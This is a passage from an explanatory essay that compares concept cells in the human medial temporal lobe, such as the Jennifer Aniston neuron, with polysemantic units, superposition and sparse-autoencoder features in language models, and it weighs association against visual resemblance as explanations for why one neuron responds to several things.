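# Concept cells in the human hippocampus and the interpretation of polysemantic features in language models

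## What are concept cells, polysemantic neurons and superposition?

Concept cells are neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to different pictures of one person, place or object, and to its written or spoken name. This part of the brain contains the hippocampus, amygdala, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal cortex, and damage to it makes it hard to form new memories. The most famous concept cell responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. It also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*.

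Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, also contain units that respond to several things, often with no visible link between them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. They usually explain it by superposition, meaning that the model represents more things than it has dimensions, so unrelated things share units. Neuroscientists explain the Aniston and Kudrow cell differently, by the association between the two women in memory. The question here is whether the neuroscientists' explanation also fits language models better than superposition does, and what that would mean for anyone who names a model's unit after a human concept.

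### Recording single neurons in patients

The recordings come mostly from people with epilepsy. Drugs fail to control the seizures of about a quarter of patients, according to Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*. For some of them, a surgeon can remove the tissue where the seizures begin. When scans and scalp recordings don't clearly show where that is, the surgeon inserts thin depth electrodes into the suspected areas, choosing the locations only on clinical grounds. The patient then stays in hospital for days or a couple of weeks while the staff wait for seizures.

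Researchers add a bundle of microwires, each 40 micrometres wide, which runs through the hollow electrode and sticks out a few millimetres beyond its tip. Each wire picks up spikes, or brief electrical pulses, from nearby neurons. Software then filters the signal, marks the pulses that rise above the noise, and groups them by shape, because different neurons tend to produce differently shaped spikes on the same wire. A well-separated group is called a "single unit" and is presumably one neuron. If the signal is too poor to separate the neurons, the group is called a "multi-unit". On one wire, Rey and colleagues detected 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. About 1% of them belonged to a unit that responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal, and this response did not show in the unsorted total.

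To find out what a neuron responds to, the experimenters show the patient about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives. Each picture appears six times, for one second each time, in shuffled order, and the patient presses a key to say whether it shows a person. A few hours later, the experimenters show a new set of pictures, chosen based on which ones drew a response in this screening session.

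### The studies of 2005 and 2009

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, used this procedure with eight patients and recorded 993 units. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, where a response meant at least two spikes and a firing rate more than five standard deviations above baseline. The responsive units were very selective, reacting on average to 2.8% of the pictures.

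The Aniston neuron, in the left posterior hippocampus, fired to all seven photographs of Aniston by herself and responded very weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures in the session. It fired nearly five spikes per presentation of those seven photographs, against a baseline close to zero. A neuron in another patient fired to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to Berry dressed as Catwoman and to the letters of her name. It did not fire to other pictures of Catwoman. A face, a mask and a string of letters have no set of visual details in common, so Quian Quiroga and colleagues concluded that the neuron represented the person's identity.

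To avoid relying on striking examples, the 2005 study also measured how well each responsive unit's spike counts separated pictures of one individual from all the other pictures, and compared the score with those for 99 random groupings of the pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 units beat every random grouping. Eight of the 132 responded selectively to a person and to that person's written name. Eight of the 51 responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object, and six of those eight were multi-units. A multi-unit that responds to two people may be two neurons that respond to one person each, so the data provide little evidence about whether a single neuron can respond to more than one individual or object.

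In 2009 Quian Quiroga's group also tested responses to sound. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes their description of a hippocampal neuron that fired in response to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, her written name, and her name spoken by a computer. It also responded, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

Recordings count against the idea that the brain keeps one neuron for each person we know, which neuroscientists have called the "grandmother cell" since the 1960s. If a neuron responded to only one thing in the world, experimenters would be very unlikely to find a picture that drives it in half an hour with only 100 pictures to try. Rey and colleagues report that researchers used the success rate of such searches to estimate that fewer than a million of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe take part in representing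 any one concept, and that each neuron takes part in 50 to 150 concepts. These are upper bounds, because the experimenters chose pictures that mattered to the patient and because the most selective neurons are the easiest to miss. Still, "the Aniston neuron" is named after the item that happened to be in the set. The neurons that fire together for one concept form its assembly, and a neuron can belong to several assemblies.

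### Neurons and features in a language model

A model neuron is much simpler. It holds one number, which the network computes by multiplying the neuron's inputs by learned weights, adding the results and a constant, and passing the sum through a simple function. This is often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a neuron has weight 1 on evidence that a text mentions Aniston, weight 0.5 on evidence that it is about television, and a constant of −1. It outputs 0.5 when both are present and 0 when only one is.

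The numbers in one layer at a given moment make up its activation. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. For two neurons this space is a plane, and for the 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied it has 512 dimensions.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the term is hard to define satisfactorily, but they and most of the field treat a feature as a direction in activation space. The standard example uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near the embedding for "queen".

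In a smaller example, in two dimensions, Aniston is the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the Eiffel Tower is (−0.6, 0.8). A text that mentions both is represented by their sum, (0.2, 1.4). We can measure how strongly Aniston is present by multiplying each coordinate of this sum by the matching coordinate of her direction and adding the results, which gives 0.16 + 0.84 = 1. The same calculation for the Eiffel Tower also gives 1. Because the two directions are at right angles, the presence of one concept doesn't change the measurement of the other.

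### Polysemantic is a description, superposition an explanation

In that example, the second coordinate is 0.6 for Aniston and 0.8 for the Eiffel Tower, so anyone who studied that neuron alone would call it polysemantic. But the features are not in superposition, because the plane has two dimensions, enough for both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation of this kind to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. Rotating the axes changes what each neuron responds to but not the angles between the features.

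A third feature, for Lisa Kudrow, lies along (1, 0). No third direction in a plane can be at right angles to both of the others, and this one overlaps with Aniston's by 0.8. A text that mentions only Aniston therefore gives a reading of 0.8 for Kudrow. This unwanted contribution is called interference. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap in this way. This works only if the features' values can still be recovered, a condition that Shi and colleagues include in their definition. Recovery is easiest when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. If only one of the three is ever present at a time, a decoder can identify it from the point's direction.

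Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, exactly one of which is present at a time, each with a different correct next word. The average prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though no feature directions are packed together. The blog post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes another route, in which two features that tend to occur together may share a neuron because one number can summarise both. The post expresses doubt that this explains the clearest cases in language models, where the things that share a neuron look entirely unrelated.

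Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for neurons with several responses. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term to work by Rigotti and colleagues on the prefrontal cortex, where neurons encoded combinations of variables in a complex task. The mixing is nonlinear when the response to a combination differs from the sum of the responses to its parts, as with the model neuron above that responded only to Aniston and television together. Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends largely on which variables the observer lists. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* classes even the Aniston neuron as mixed, because it responds to a conjunction such as "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired" but to none of these alone. If the variable is "Jennifer Aniston", the same neuron's selectivity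 is close to pure.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

If features are directions and do not line up with neurons, somebody has to find them. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, it turns an activation $x$ into a list of strengths $f(x)$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

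$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as the ReLU, the $W$s and $b$s are learned weights and constants, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. Each dictionary item is a latent. Training lowers the sum of two terms, the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty on the strengths:

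$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_1$$

Suppose the dictionary holds the three directions from the plane, and the activation is (0.8, 0.6). This activation is exactly equal to both 1 × Aniston and 1.25 × Kudrow plus 0.75 × Eiffel Tower. The total strength is 1 in the first description and 2 in the second, so the penalty favours Aniston alone.

A latent is an item in an autoencoder's dictionary. Bricken et al. focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for the 512 neurons they studied. He et al. trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents on a model from the Qwen family, and similar public collections exist for the Gemma and Llama models. Showing that the model itself uses a feature in a latent's direction requires further evidence.

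### Three ways for two things to be related

"Related" is too loose a word for comparing a brain cell with a model's unit, because two items can be related by category, appearance or association. Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry share a category because both are film actresses. Aniston and a stranger with the same face and hair look alike. Aniston and the series *Friends* are linked by association, a connection between two particular items that comes from experience or co-occurrence. Experience can create such a link quickly. Kubska and Kamiński (2021), in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, describe experiments that linked two unrelated items by showing them in a composite picture, such as Aniston in front of the Eiffel Tower.

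The famous pair, Aniston and Kudrow, is a poor test case because they are both blonde actresses as well as co-stars. Other pairs are also ambiguous. National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam* reports that one neuron in the 2009 study fired to Luke Skywalker and Yoda, who share a film, and another to snakes and spiders, which could be linked by category or by a common fear. A unit in the 2005 study responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple in India. The patient thought both were the Sydney Opera House, so the unit was responding to what the patient saw as one building.

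Just as different things can look alike, words with different meanings can share a spelling, such as the sitcom *Friends* and the ordinary word "friends". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) argue in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that researchers often mistake a neuron's response to a shared spelling for superposition. For example, a neuron active for both a lender and a riverside may be responding to the word "bank".

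### Two accounts of a shared unit

On the associative account, a unit responds to several things because they are associated, and the overlap carries information. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) describes this in terms of assemblies of neurons. Different pictures of Luke Skywalker, and his name, activate largely the same neurons. Yoda activates a mostly different set, and the small overlap between the two sets encodes the association. On this view, a neuron that fires to both Aniston and Kudrow encodes part of what the patient knows about *Friends*.

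According to the capacity account, a unit responds to several things because space is limited, and the overlap is a drawback to minimize. Elhage and colleagues reason this way, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls polysemanticity a possible "efficient coding strategy under dimension pressure". If features occur independently of one another, this account gives no reason for features that share a unit to be related in meaning, so a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston could as easily respond to HTTP requests as to Lisa Kudrow.

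It seems possible to measure whether the things that share a unit are related, particularly by association, more often than expected by chance. Their relatedness has to be measured independently of the unit, because people readily find patterns. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and others in which the inputs that most strongly activated random directions in a language model formed coherent patterns about as often as the inputs that most strongly activated trained neurons.

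The two accounts may also be closer than this suggests. In the plane, a text that mentioned only Aniston gave a reading of 0.8 for Kudrow, which counted as an error because Kudrow was absent. But if most texts that mention one actress also mention the other, 0.8 is a decent guess.

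## When a hippocampal neuron responds to several things, are they related?

The 2005 recordings left it unclear whether one neuron could respond to two people, because most of the units that seemed to do so were multi-units. By 2016, De Falco and colleagues had data on 129 single units that responded to more than one picture, from 99 sessions with 49 patients. That was enough to check whether pairs like Aniston and Kudrow are coincidences that researchers happened to notice, or whether neurons in the medial temporal lobe tend to respond to related things.

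### How to score an association

De Falco and colleagues used the same screening procedure as the earlier studies, with about 100 pictures of people and places, some picked to suit the patient's interests. They also kept the 2005 threshold for a response, applying it to the median number of spikes across a picture's six showings, between 200 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A burst of spikes on one or two showings was therefore not enough. The spike counts also had to differ significantly, by a t-test, from those just before the picture.

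In 24 of the sessions, 12 patients also rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they related the two pictures in a pair. A hundred pictures make 4,950 pairs, too many to rate, so each patient rated pairs from only 10 to 15 pictures, including the ones a neuron had responded to.

To cover the remaining pairs and patients, De Falco and colleagues used a web search engine. They counted the pages that mentioned each person or place, and the pages that mentioned both members of each pair. Their score builds on pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two items occur together than they would by chance:

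$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of pages that mention item $i$, and $P(i,j)$ is the share that mention both $i$ and $j$. Suppose there are a billion pages, of which 10 million mention Aniston and 2 million mention Kudrow. If the two names were spread across pages at random, about 20,000 pages would mention both. If 1.28 million pages mention both, which is 64 times as many, the score is 6. A pair that appears together exactly as often as expected by chance scores 0. De Falco and colleagues then rescaled the scores within each session so that the average pair scored 0 and a pair one standard deviation above average scored 1.

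The web score leaves out patients' relatives because a web search gives no useful information about them. It also doesn't capture any private reason a patient might have for connecting two celebrities. Still, it correlated with the personal ratings for 11 of the 12 patients. The agreement was best for closely associated pairs such as Bill and Hillary Clinton.

### The test and its result

For each neuron, De Falco and colleagues compared two kinds of pair. In a driving pair, both pictures make the neuron respond. In a mixed pair, only one of them does. If a session has $N$ pictures and a set $R$ of $k$ pictures drives the neuron, the mean association scores $AS$ are

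$$AS_{\text{driving}}=\frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}}\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in R}}a_{ij},\qquad AS_{\text{mixed}}=\frac{1}{k(N-k)}\sum_{i\in R}\,\sum_{j\notin R}a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the association score of pictures $i$ and $j$. Take a session with only four pictures, in which a neuron responds to Aniston and Kudrow but not to the Eiffel Tower or Mike Tyson. There is one driving pair, and say it scores 2. There are four mixed pairs, and say they score 0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and 0, which averages −0.1. The neuron counts in favour of association because 2 is larger than −0.1. Pairs in which neither picture drives the neuron, such as Tyson and the Eiffel Tower, don't enter the calculation.

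Using the patients' own ratings, driving pairs scored higher than mixed pairs across the 19 single units that had more than one response (P < 0.005). One of these neurons, in the hippocampus, responded to three of the patient's relatives and two celebrities. The patient had rated both celebrities as related to one of these relatives. The neuron's driving pairs averaged 0.89 and its mixed pairs 0.12. "Family" does not describe what the neuron responded to, because it responded to the two celebrities and did not respond to every family member in the set.

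The web scores showed the same pattern with much more data. Driving pairs were more associated than mixed pairs for the 129 single units (P < 10⁻⁷) and for 132 multi-units (P < 10⁻⁵). For the single units, the gap was wider with personal ratings than with web scores, as expected if the neurons follow the patient's own memory rather than general knowledge. That comparison is rough because the patients rated a small selection of pictures, while the web scores covered nearly all of them.

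Spike-sorting errors are unlikely to have produced the result. De Falco and colleagues checked 72 electrodes that had picked up more than one responsive unit and found that neighbouring units responded to associated things no more than expected by chance. Mistaking two neighbours for one neuron would therefore add unrelated pairs to the data and make the effect look weaker than it is.

### How strong is the tendency?

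A very small P value can go with a modest effect. To measure the effect's size, De Falco and colleagues took all 550 units that had responded to at least one picture and calculated how often a unit that responded to one member of a pair also responded to the other. The probability was about 4% for strongly associated pairs and about 1% for weakly associated pairs. Strong association therefore made a shared response roughly four times as likely, but still unlikely.

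These rates can also be used to test a stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that when a neuron responds to more than one concept, "these concepts are typically related". Suppose a neuron responds to one picture in a set of 100, and 5 of the other 99 are strongly associated with that picture and 94 weakly. On average, it would also respond to 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 of the strong associates and 94 × 0.01 = 0.94 of the rest, so only about one further response in six would be to a strong associate. For half of them to be, the set would have to contain about 20 strong associates. The real sets may have contained many, since the experimenters chose pictures around the patient's interests, and some pairs with weak web scores will have had a personal connection for the patient. But the web data alone support "related more often than chance" better than "typically related".

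The results for individual neurons are similarly mixed. For each neuron, De Falco and colleagues multiplied its responses to every two pictures, which gives a large value only when both responses are strong, and checked whether these products lined up with the association scores. This method needs no cut-off for what counts as a response. They then shuffled the neuron's responses 1,000 times to see how good a match chance would give. The match was better than in the shuffled data for 76 of 399 units (19%), compared with the 20 or so (5%) expected by chance. They also tried to predict association scores from a neuron's responses, and succeeded for 62 of 345 units (18%).

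They attribute the low percentages to sparseness. For example, a neuron in the entorhinal cortex fired to Superman and Mr. Incredible but not to Homer Simpson. It failed the test (P = 0.13) even though the two superheroes are clearly related, because a single related pair is hard to detect among thousands of others. A hippocampal neuron that fired to several basketball players and some other sportsmen passed easily. Sparseness is a good reason not to treat the other 81% as evidence against association, but they aren't evidence for it either, since a neuron with two unrelated responses would also fail the test.

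### Fame, category and looks

Fame does not appear to explain why associated people drive the same neuron. Two very famous people could have a high association score and share a neuron with little connection to each other, because neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond more often to familiar people. To test this, De Falco and colleagues replaced each pair's association score with a fame score, the product of the two items' separate page counts. Driving pairs were no more famous than mixed pairs (P = 0.8 for single units). The association effect also held whether both items were famous, both were relatively obscure, or only one was famous.

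Another possibility is that the neurons respond to broad categories. Web pages that mention one actor often mention other actors, so a neuron that responded to actors in general would have highly associated driving pairs. To test this, De Falco and colleagues compared the score of each pair of actors that drove a neuron only with the scores of other pairs of actors. The driving pairs were still more associated (P < 0.005, from 103 single units). The same was true when a neuron responded to an actor and a place, and they compared that pair only with other pairs of an actor and a place (P < 0.01, from 102 single units). The multi-units showed the same trend in both tests, but it wasn't significant. A broad category such as "actor" can't produce either result, and the second is especially useful because an actor and a place share no obvious category.

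The control for visual similarity is much weaker. De Falco and colleagues reduced each picture to a grey image of 160 by 160 pixels and compared the brightness of each pair point by point. They also used two measures that tolerate a shift in position, one of which calculates how much brightness must move to turn one image into the other. On all three measures, driving pairs stood out from mixed pairs less than they did on the association score, although the point-by-point measure fell short of significance for multi-units.

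Brightness is a poor measure of whether two people look alike. Two photographs of the same woman, one against a dark wall and the other on a beach, may differ more in brightness than a photograph of her and one of a stranger against the same wall. Association separates the pairs better than brightness does, but this doesn't show that association still matters among people who look equally alike. The control therefore rules out a crude response to light and dark, but some of these neurons may still respond to a type of face.

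### Why "cast of *Friends*" is a poor name

Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* recounts that the experimenters returned the day after they found the Aniston neuron with many more pictures related to her, and the neuron also fired to Kudrow. This pair is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in a set full of things related to Aniston, almost any second response would have been to something related to her. The statistics of De Falco and colleagues are stronger evidence because they include the pictures the neuron did not respond to.

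The neuron did not fire to the other actors in *Friends*, although it should have if it represented the show's cast. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, take this as evidence that the neuron encodes a particular link between two people and not membership of a group. The 4% figure makes the lack of response unsurprising, since a neuron does not respond to most of the close associates of anything it responds to. The associative account can explain why the neuron was more likely to respond to Kudrow than to a random celebrity, but not why it responded to her and not to Courteney Cox or David Schwimmer.

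Arruda and Quian Quiroga give a similar example from the *Rocky* films. A neuron fired to various photographs of Mr. T and to his written name. It also fired to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who plays Rocky. They conclude that the neuron did not encode the characters of *Rocky* as a category. But the narrower category "Rocky's opponents" would fit, because Mr. T and Lundgren both play boxers who fight Rocky. A picture of Carl Weathers, who plays the opponent in the first two films, would test this, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga don't mention one. Several categories will usually fit when a neuron is known to respond to two people and not to a third.

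In Arruda and Quian Quiroga's third example, a hippocampal neuron responded to the inside and outside of an airplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!* (1980). Nielsen does not look like an airplane, and no ordinary category contains both. They point out that even here it is unclear what links the two. The patient may have known as a fact that Nielsen was in the film, or may have remembered watching it.

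There may also have been no link. If the neuron had responded to Nielsen and a ship, someone would have thought of *The Poseidon Adventure*, in which he plays the captain. Researchers who have recorded hundreds of neurons can choose which pairs to publish, and famous people have done enough things to be connected with almost anything. A search engine score is better evidence than any of these examples because it isn't an explanation someone devised after seeing what the neuron responded to.

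De Falco and colleagues report a cell in the parahippocampal cortex for which the link between responses is easier to identify. It fired to pictures of two researchers who were running the experiments with the patient, but not to a third researcher who also worked with the patient. "Experimenters" would therefore be a poor name for this cell, just as "cast of *Friends*" is for the Aniston neuron.

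### Do these neurons respond to people who look alike?

Cao, Wang and colleagues, including De Falco, offer another explanation in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (2025). They argue that many neurons that respond to several people do so because those people look alike.

Cao and colleagues used only faces in their main experiment. Twelve patients looked at 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, and pressed a button whenever the same photograph appeared twice in a row. The researchers recorded 2,082 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus and analysed the 1,577 that fired often enough. They counted a neuron as selective if its firing differed between celebrities (P < 0.05) and if its response to at least one of them was two standard deviations above its average response to all 50. Of the 155 neurons that met both criteria, 53 responded to one person and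 102 responded to several, about 2.5 on average.

Cao and colleagues measured resemblance with a neural network trained to recognise faces. The network represents each photograph as thousands of numbers, and a standard technique uses these to place the photographs on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The photographs group by traits such as sex and skin tone. The network has no information about careers or marriages, so appearing in the same series doesn't bring two people closer together on the map.

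Cao and colleagues marked each photograph on the map with a neuron's firing rate and smoothed the rates across the map. They then shuffled the responses 1,000 times and defined the neuron's region as an area where the real smoothed rates were higher than the shuffled ones. For 42 of the 102 neurons that responded to several people, all of those people fell within a single region. These regions covered between about 2% and 10% of the map, so two celebrities picked at random would rarely share one. Each neuron had more than one chance to qualify, because Cao and colleagues made a map for each of several layers of the network. No single layer accounted for more than 30 of the 42 neurons.

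This would not matter for the associative account if resemblance and association were independent, but they aren't. Five patients rated all 1,225 pairs of celebrities, first for how conceptually related they were and later for how similar they looked. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.40 on average, and at 0.52 in 40 people from the general population. Cao and colleagues then asked which of the two measures distinguished the people each neuron responded to from the others. They could do this for 62 neurons:

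| | Visual similarity accounts for the response | Visual similarity does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Association accounts for the response** | 21 | 6 |
| **Association does not** | 16 | 19 |

Visual similarity accounted for 37 neurons and association for 27, with a large overlap. The 16 neurons in the lower left are the best evidence for the visual explanation, because the people who drove them were, if anything, less associated with each other than other pairs were. The 6 neurons in the upper right show the opposite pattern. The classification of any one neuron is uncertain, though, because a neuron that responds to two people has only one driving pair to compare with 96 mixed pairs, and a neuron that responds to three people has only three driving pairs.

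The web score, which had worked well for De Falco and colleagues, was no higher for driving pairs than for other pairs, either for the neurons with a single region (P = 0.43) or for the rest (P = 0.45). This conflicts with the 2016 result, but the score might have done worse in this setting for several reasons. It correlated at only 0.16 with people's average ratings of the same celebrities. The experimenters also used the same 50 faces for every patient instead of choosing people who mattered to that patient, and the set included no places or relatives.

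### The objections

Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject the visual explanation. Quian Quiroga co-wrote the 2005 and 2016 studies, so he is not neutral, but the criticisms are specific enough to check.

Their main complaint is that Cao and colleagues showed each photograph only once and used a lenient threshold for a response, so many responses could be false positives. The single showing matters less, because there were ten photographs of each person. The lenient threshold is a real problem. At P < 0.05, about 79 of the 1,577 neurons would pass the first step by chance, and the second step removes few of them, because among 50 random values one will typically be two standard deviations above the mean. Perhaps a third to a half of the 155 selective neurons are therefore noise. But noise does not easily explain why a neuron's preferred people so often fell in one region of the map, since it would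 scatter them. Cao and colleagues also found both visual and associative neurons when they reanalysed a public dataset of neurons that responded to familiar faces.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga also find the regions arbitrary in shape, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside. The best answer to this objection is a test in which Cao and colleagues took regions they had found with the celebrity photographs and showed the same patients the faces of strangers, many of them twins. For the 26 neurons whose regions contained some of these new faces, responses were stronger to faces inside the region than to faces outside it (P = 0.008). The regions help to predict responses to new faces, so they aren't arbitrary, but the difference was small, at about 0.18 standard deviations.

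Arruda and Quian Quiroga raise a further objection, arguing that a delay of 438 milliseconds is too long for visual perception and suggests memory. But that was the delay for neurons that responded to a single person, and the neurons in dispute responded after 264 milliseconds.

Finally, they argue that conceptual relations among the faces might be driving the responses. Strangers' faces can test this, because a patient has no memories that link them. Cao and colleagues found neurons with regions for strangers' faces and for computer-generated ones, so some neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus do respond to how a face looks. But that finding doesn't extend to every neuron with two responses. Mr. T, a black man with a mohawk, and Dolph Lundgren, a blond Swede, look so different that a map based on appearance would be unlikely to place them side by side.

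### Objects other than faces

The same laboratory extended its explanation to objects in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025). The team showed patients 500 pictures from 50 categories, such as chairs and apples, and built the map with a network trained to recognise objects. Of 82 neurons that responded to several categories, 45 responded to categories that shared one region of the map. The network placed one picture of apples, taken indoors, among the chairs. A neuron that responded to chairs also responded to this picture but not to other pictures of apples, so the obvious category name gave the wrong prediction, as it did with "cast of *Friends*".

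"Visual" may not be the right word for what such a map captures. A network that learns to recognise objects has to place different-looking chairs near each other, so nearness on its map partly reflects what things are. The group's later paper *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* describes a related map, built from recordings in visual areas, whose clusters reflect both perceptual and conceptual relationships. In *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, Wang, Brunner and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, tried to separate the two by taking visual features from an image network and semantic features from a language model. About 10% of the neurons they tested in the amygdala and hippocampus tracked the semantic features, twice the share expected by chance. They concluded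 that the region is tuned more to semantic features than to visual ones.

None of this work on objects tests the kind of association that links Aniston and Kudrow. It uses categories such as chairs and apples, and the semantic features measure similarity of meaning. Neither map would show a patient's association between a particular actor and film, or between a celebrity and a cousin.

### What the recordings decide

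For pairs of faces, the evidence doesn't clearly show whether a neuron responds to both because the people are associated or because they look alike. People tend to rate associated celebrities as similar in appearance, and De Falco and colleagues controlled only for brightness patterns, so some of their effect for pairs of actors may come from resemblance. The same ambiguity applies to the 21 neurons for which both measures worked and to the Aniston neuron. The Aniston neuron didn't respond to the rest of the *Friends* cast, which is evidence against it representing the cast as a whole, but a neuron that responded to a certain type of blonde woman wouldn't have responded to most of the cast either.

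Some neurons respond to pairs that cross categories, such as an actor and a place, which don't look alike, and the effect of association was still there in 102 single units. Cao and colleagues showed only faces, so they could not have found such pairs. It is therefore reasonable to think that association explains some shared responses in the medial temporal lobe and resemblance explains others. Nobody knows the proportions, and about 100 pictures is a very small sample of what a patient knows.

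A better experiment would choose pictures that separate the two explanations. For a neuron that responds to Aniston, the experimenters could show David Schwimmer, her co-star, who looks nothing like her, and a stranger who looks a lot like her. They could then show the written names, which have no facial features. This would be difficult because, if the 4% rate holds for co-stars, they would have to find about 25 neurons that respond to Aniston before they could expect one that also responds to Schwimmer.

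## Does the overlap between assemblies do any work?

A neuron that responds to Aniston might also fire to a picture of Kudrow because it belongs to both women's assemblies. Or it might belong only to Aniston's assembly and fire because the picture reminded the patient of Aniston. In that case, the response is evidence only that the patient thought of Aniston, and the two assemblies may share no neurons. So we need to know whether such responses reflect overlap before asking what the overlap does.

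### Code or reminder?

Being reminded of something takes time, so the delay before a neuron fires can help test whether it fired because a picture reminded the patient of something else. De Falco and colleagues compared the delays in their data with those from an earlier experiment by Kreiman and others, in which patients recalled a picture after a cue. Neurons in that experiment took an average of 409 milliseconds to fire after the cue, about 130 milliseconds longer than when the patients saw a picture. In De Falco and colleagues' sessions, the average delay was 253 milliseconds, and the delays of two responses from the same neuron differed by only 78 milliseconds on average.

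The delays varied a lot in both experiments, with standard deviations of 291 and 129 milliseconds, so many individual responses would fit either explanation. Calling up a picture on instruction may also take longer than being reminded of a woman by her long-time co-star.

The 4% rate of shared responses to strongly associated pairs is a stronger argument that the patients weren't recalling the associates of every picture they saw. If seeing Kudrow regularly brought Aniston to mind and activated her assembly, nearly every neuron in that assembly would fire to Kudrow, and the rate would be far higher. The patients may still have recalled the associate for a few special pairs. Recording two neurons from Aniston's assembly at once would help settle whether they did, because a reminder should activate both, while a small overlap would usually include only one.

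Six showings of each picture are too few to compare a neuron's responses closely. For *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018) therefore ran follow-up sessions with six patients, in which each picture that had drawn a response was shown 25 to 35 times. Of 81 responsive units, 37 responded to more than one picture, which gave 208 pairs of responses. The two responses differed significantly in strength in only 14% of the pairs, and in delay in 19%. The neuron that fired to airplanes and to Leslie Nielsen came from this study, and a decoding program using its spike count from a single showing could not identify which of the pictures the patient was looking at better than chance.

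Some of this similarity comes from the selection method, because a picture had to pass a threshold to count as drawing a response. But most of the pictures below the threshold drew no response at all, so the neurons seem to respond in a nearly all-or-none way. The match was also better for more strongly associated pairs. When Rey and colleagues left out the quarter of pairs with the lowest association scores, the share with no difference in either response strength or delay rose from 71% to 78%. In eight units, spike counts did distinguish which picture the patient was seeing, and for six of these the driving pairs were less associated than the mixed pairs.

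These results favour overlap, because a reminder would probably produce a later and perhaps weaker response. They also mean that a neuron shared by Nielsen and airplanes carries almost no information about which is present, so that information has to come from the rest of the assembly.

### When the task calls for recall

Thinking of a concept can make its neurons fire while a patient looks at something else. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) asked twelve patients a question such as "Bigger?", then showed them two pictures from a set of four, one after the other, and had them say which picture answered it. The researchers found 61 concept neurons that responded to only one of the four pictures and also responded when the question named that item.

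One of these neurons responded to a tie, and when a strawberry followed the tie, it fired to the strawberry too. Of the 61 concept neurons, 33 behaved this way, with the extra response coming about 400 milliseconds later than the response to the preferred item. The effect disappeared when the patients only had to count red crosses between the pictures, and when they had to compare both pictures with a third item named in the question. The question "Brighter?", which patients can answer without thinking about what the pictures show, produced no reliable effect either.

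Between a quarter and a third of the neurons fired to both pictures in a trial when the question named their preferred item, even though neither picture showed it. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues describe a similar effect in reading, where a word like "she" reactivates the neurons for the person it refers to.

Someone who recorded the tie neuron only during comparisons might conclude that it represents both ties and strawberries. The 400-millisecond delay shows that the second response is a reminder, because it is about five times the average difference in timing that De Falco and colleagues found between two responses of one neuron. Most second responses in passive viewing are therefore probably not reminders, but a list of what a neuron responds to is hard to interpret without knowing what the patient was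 doing.

### Learning a new pair in half an hour

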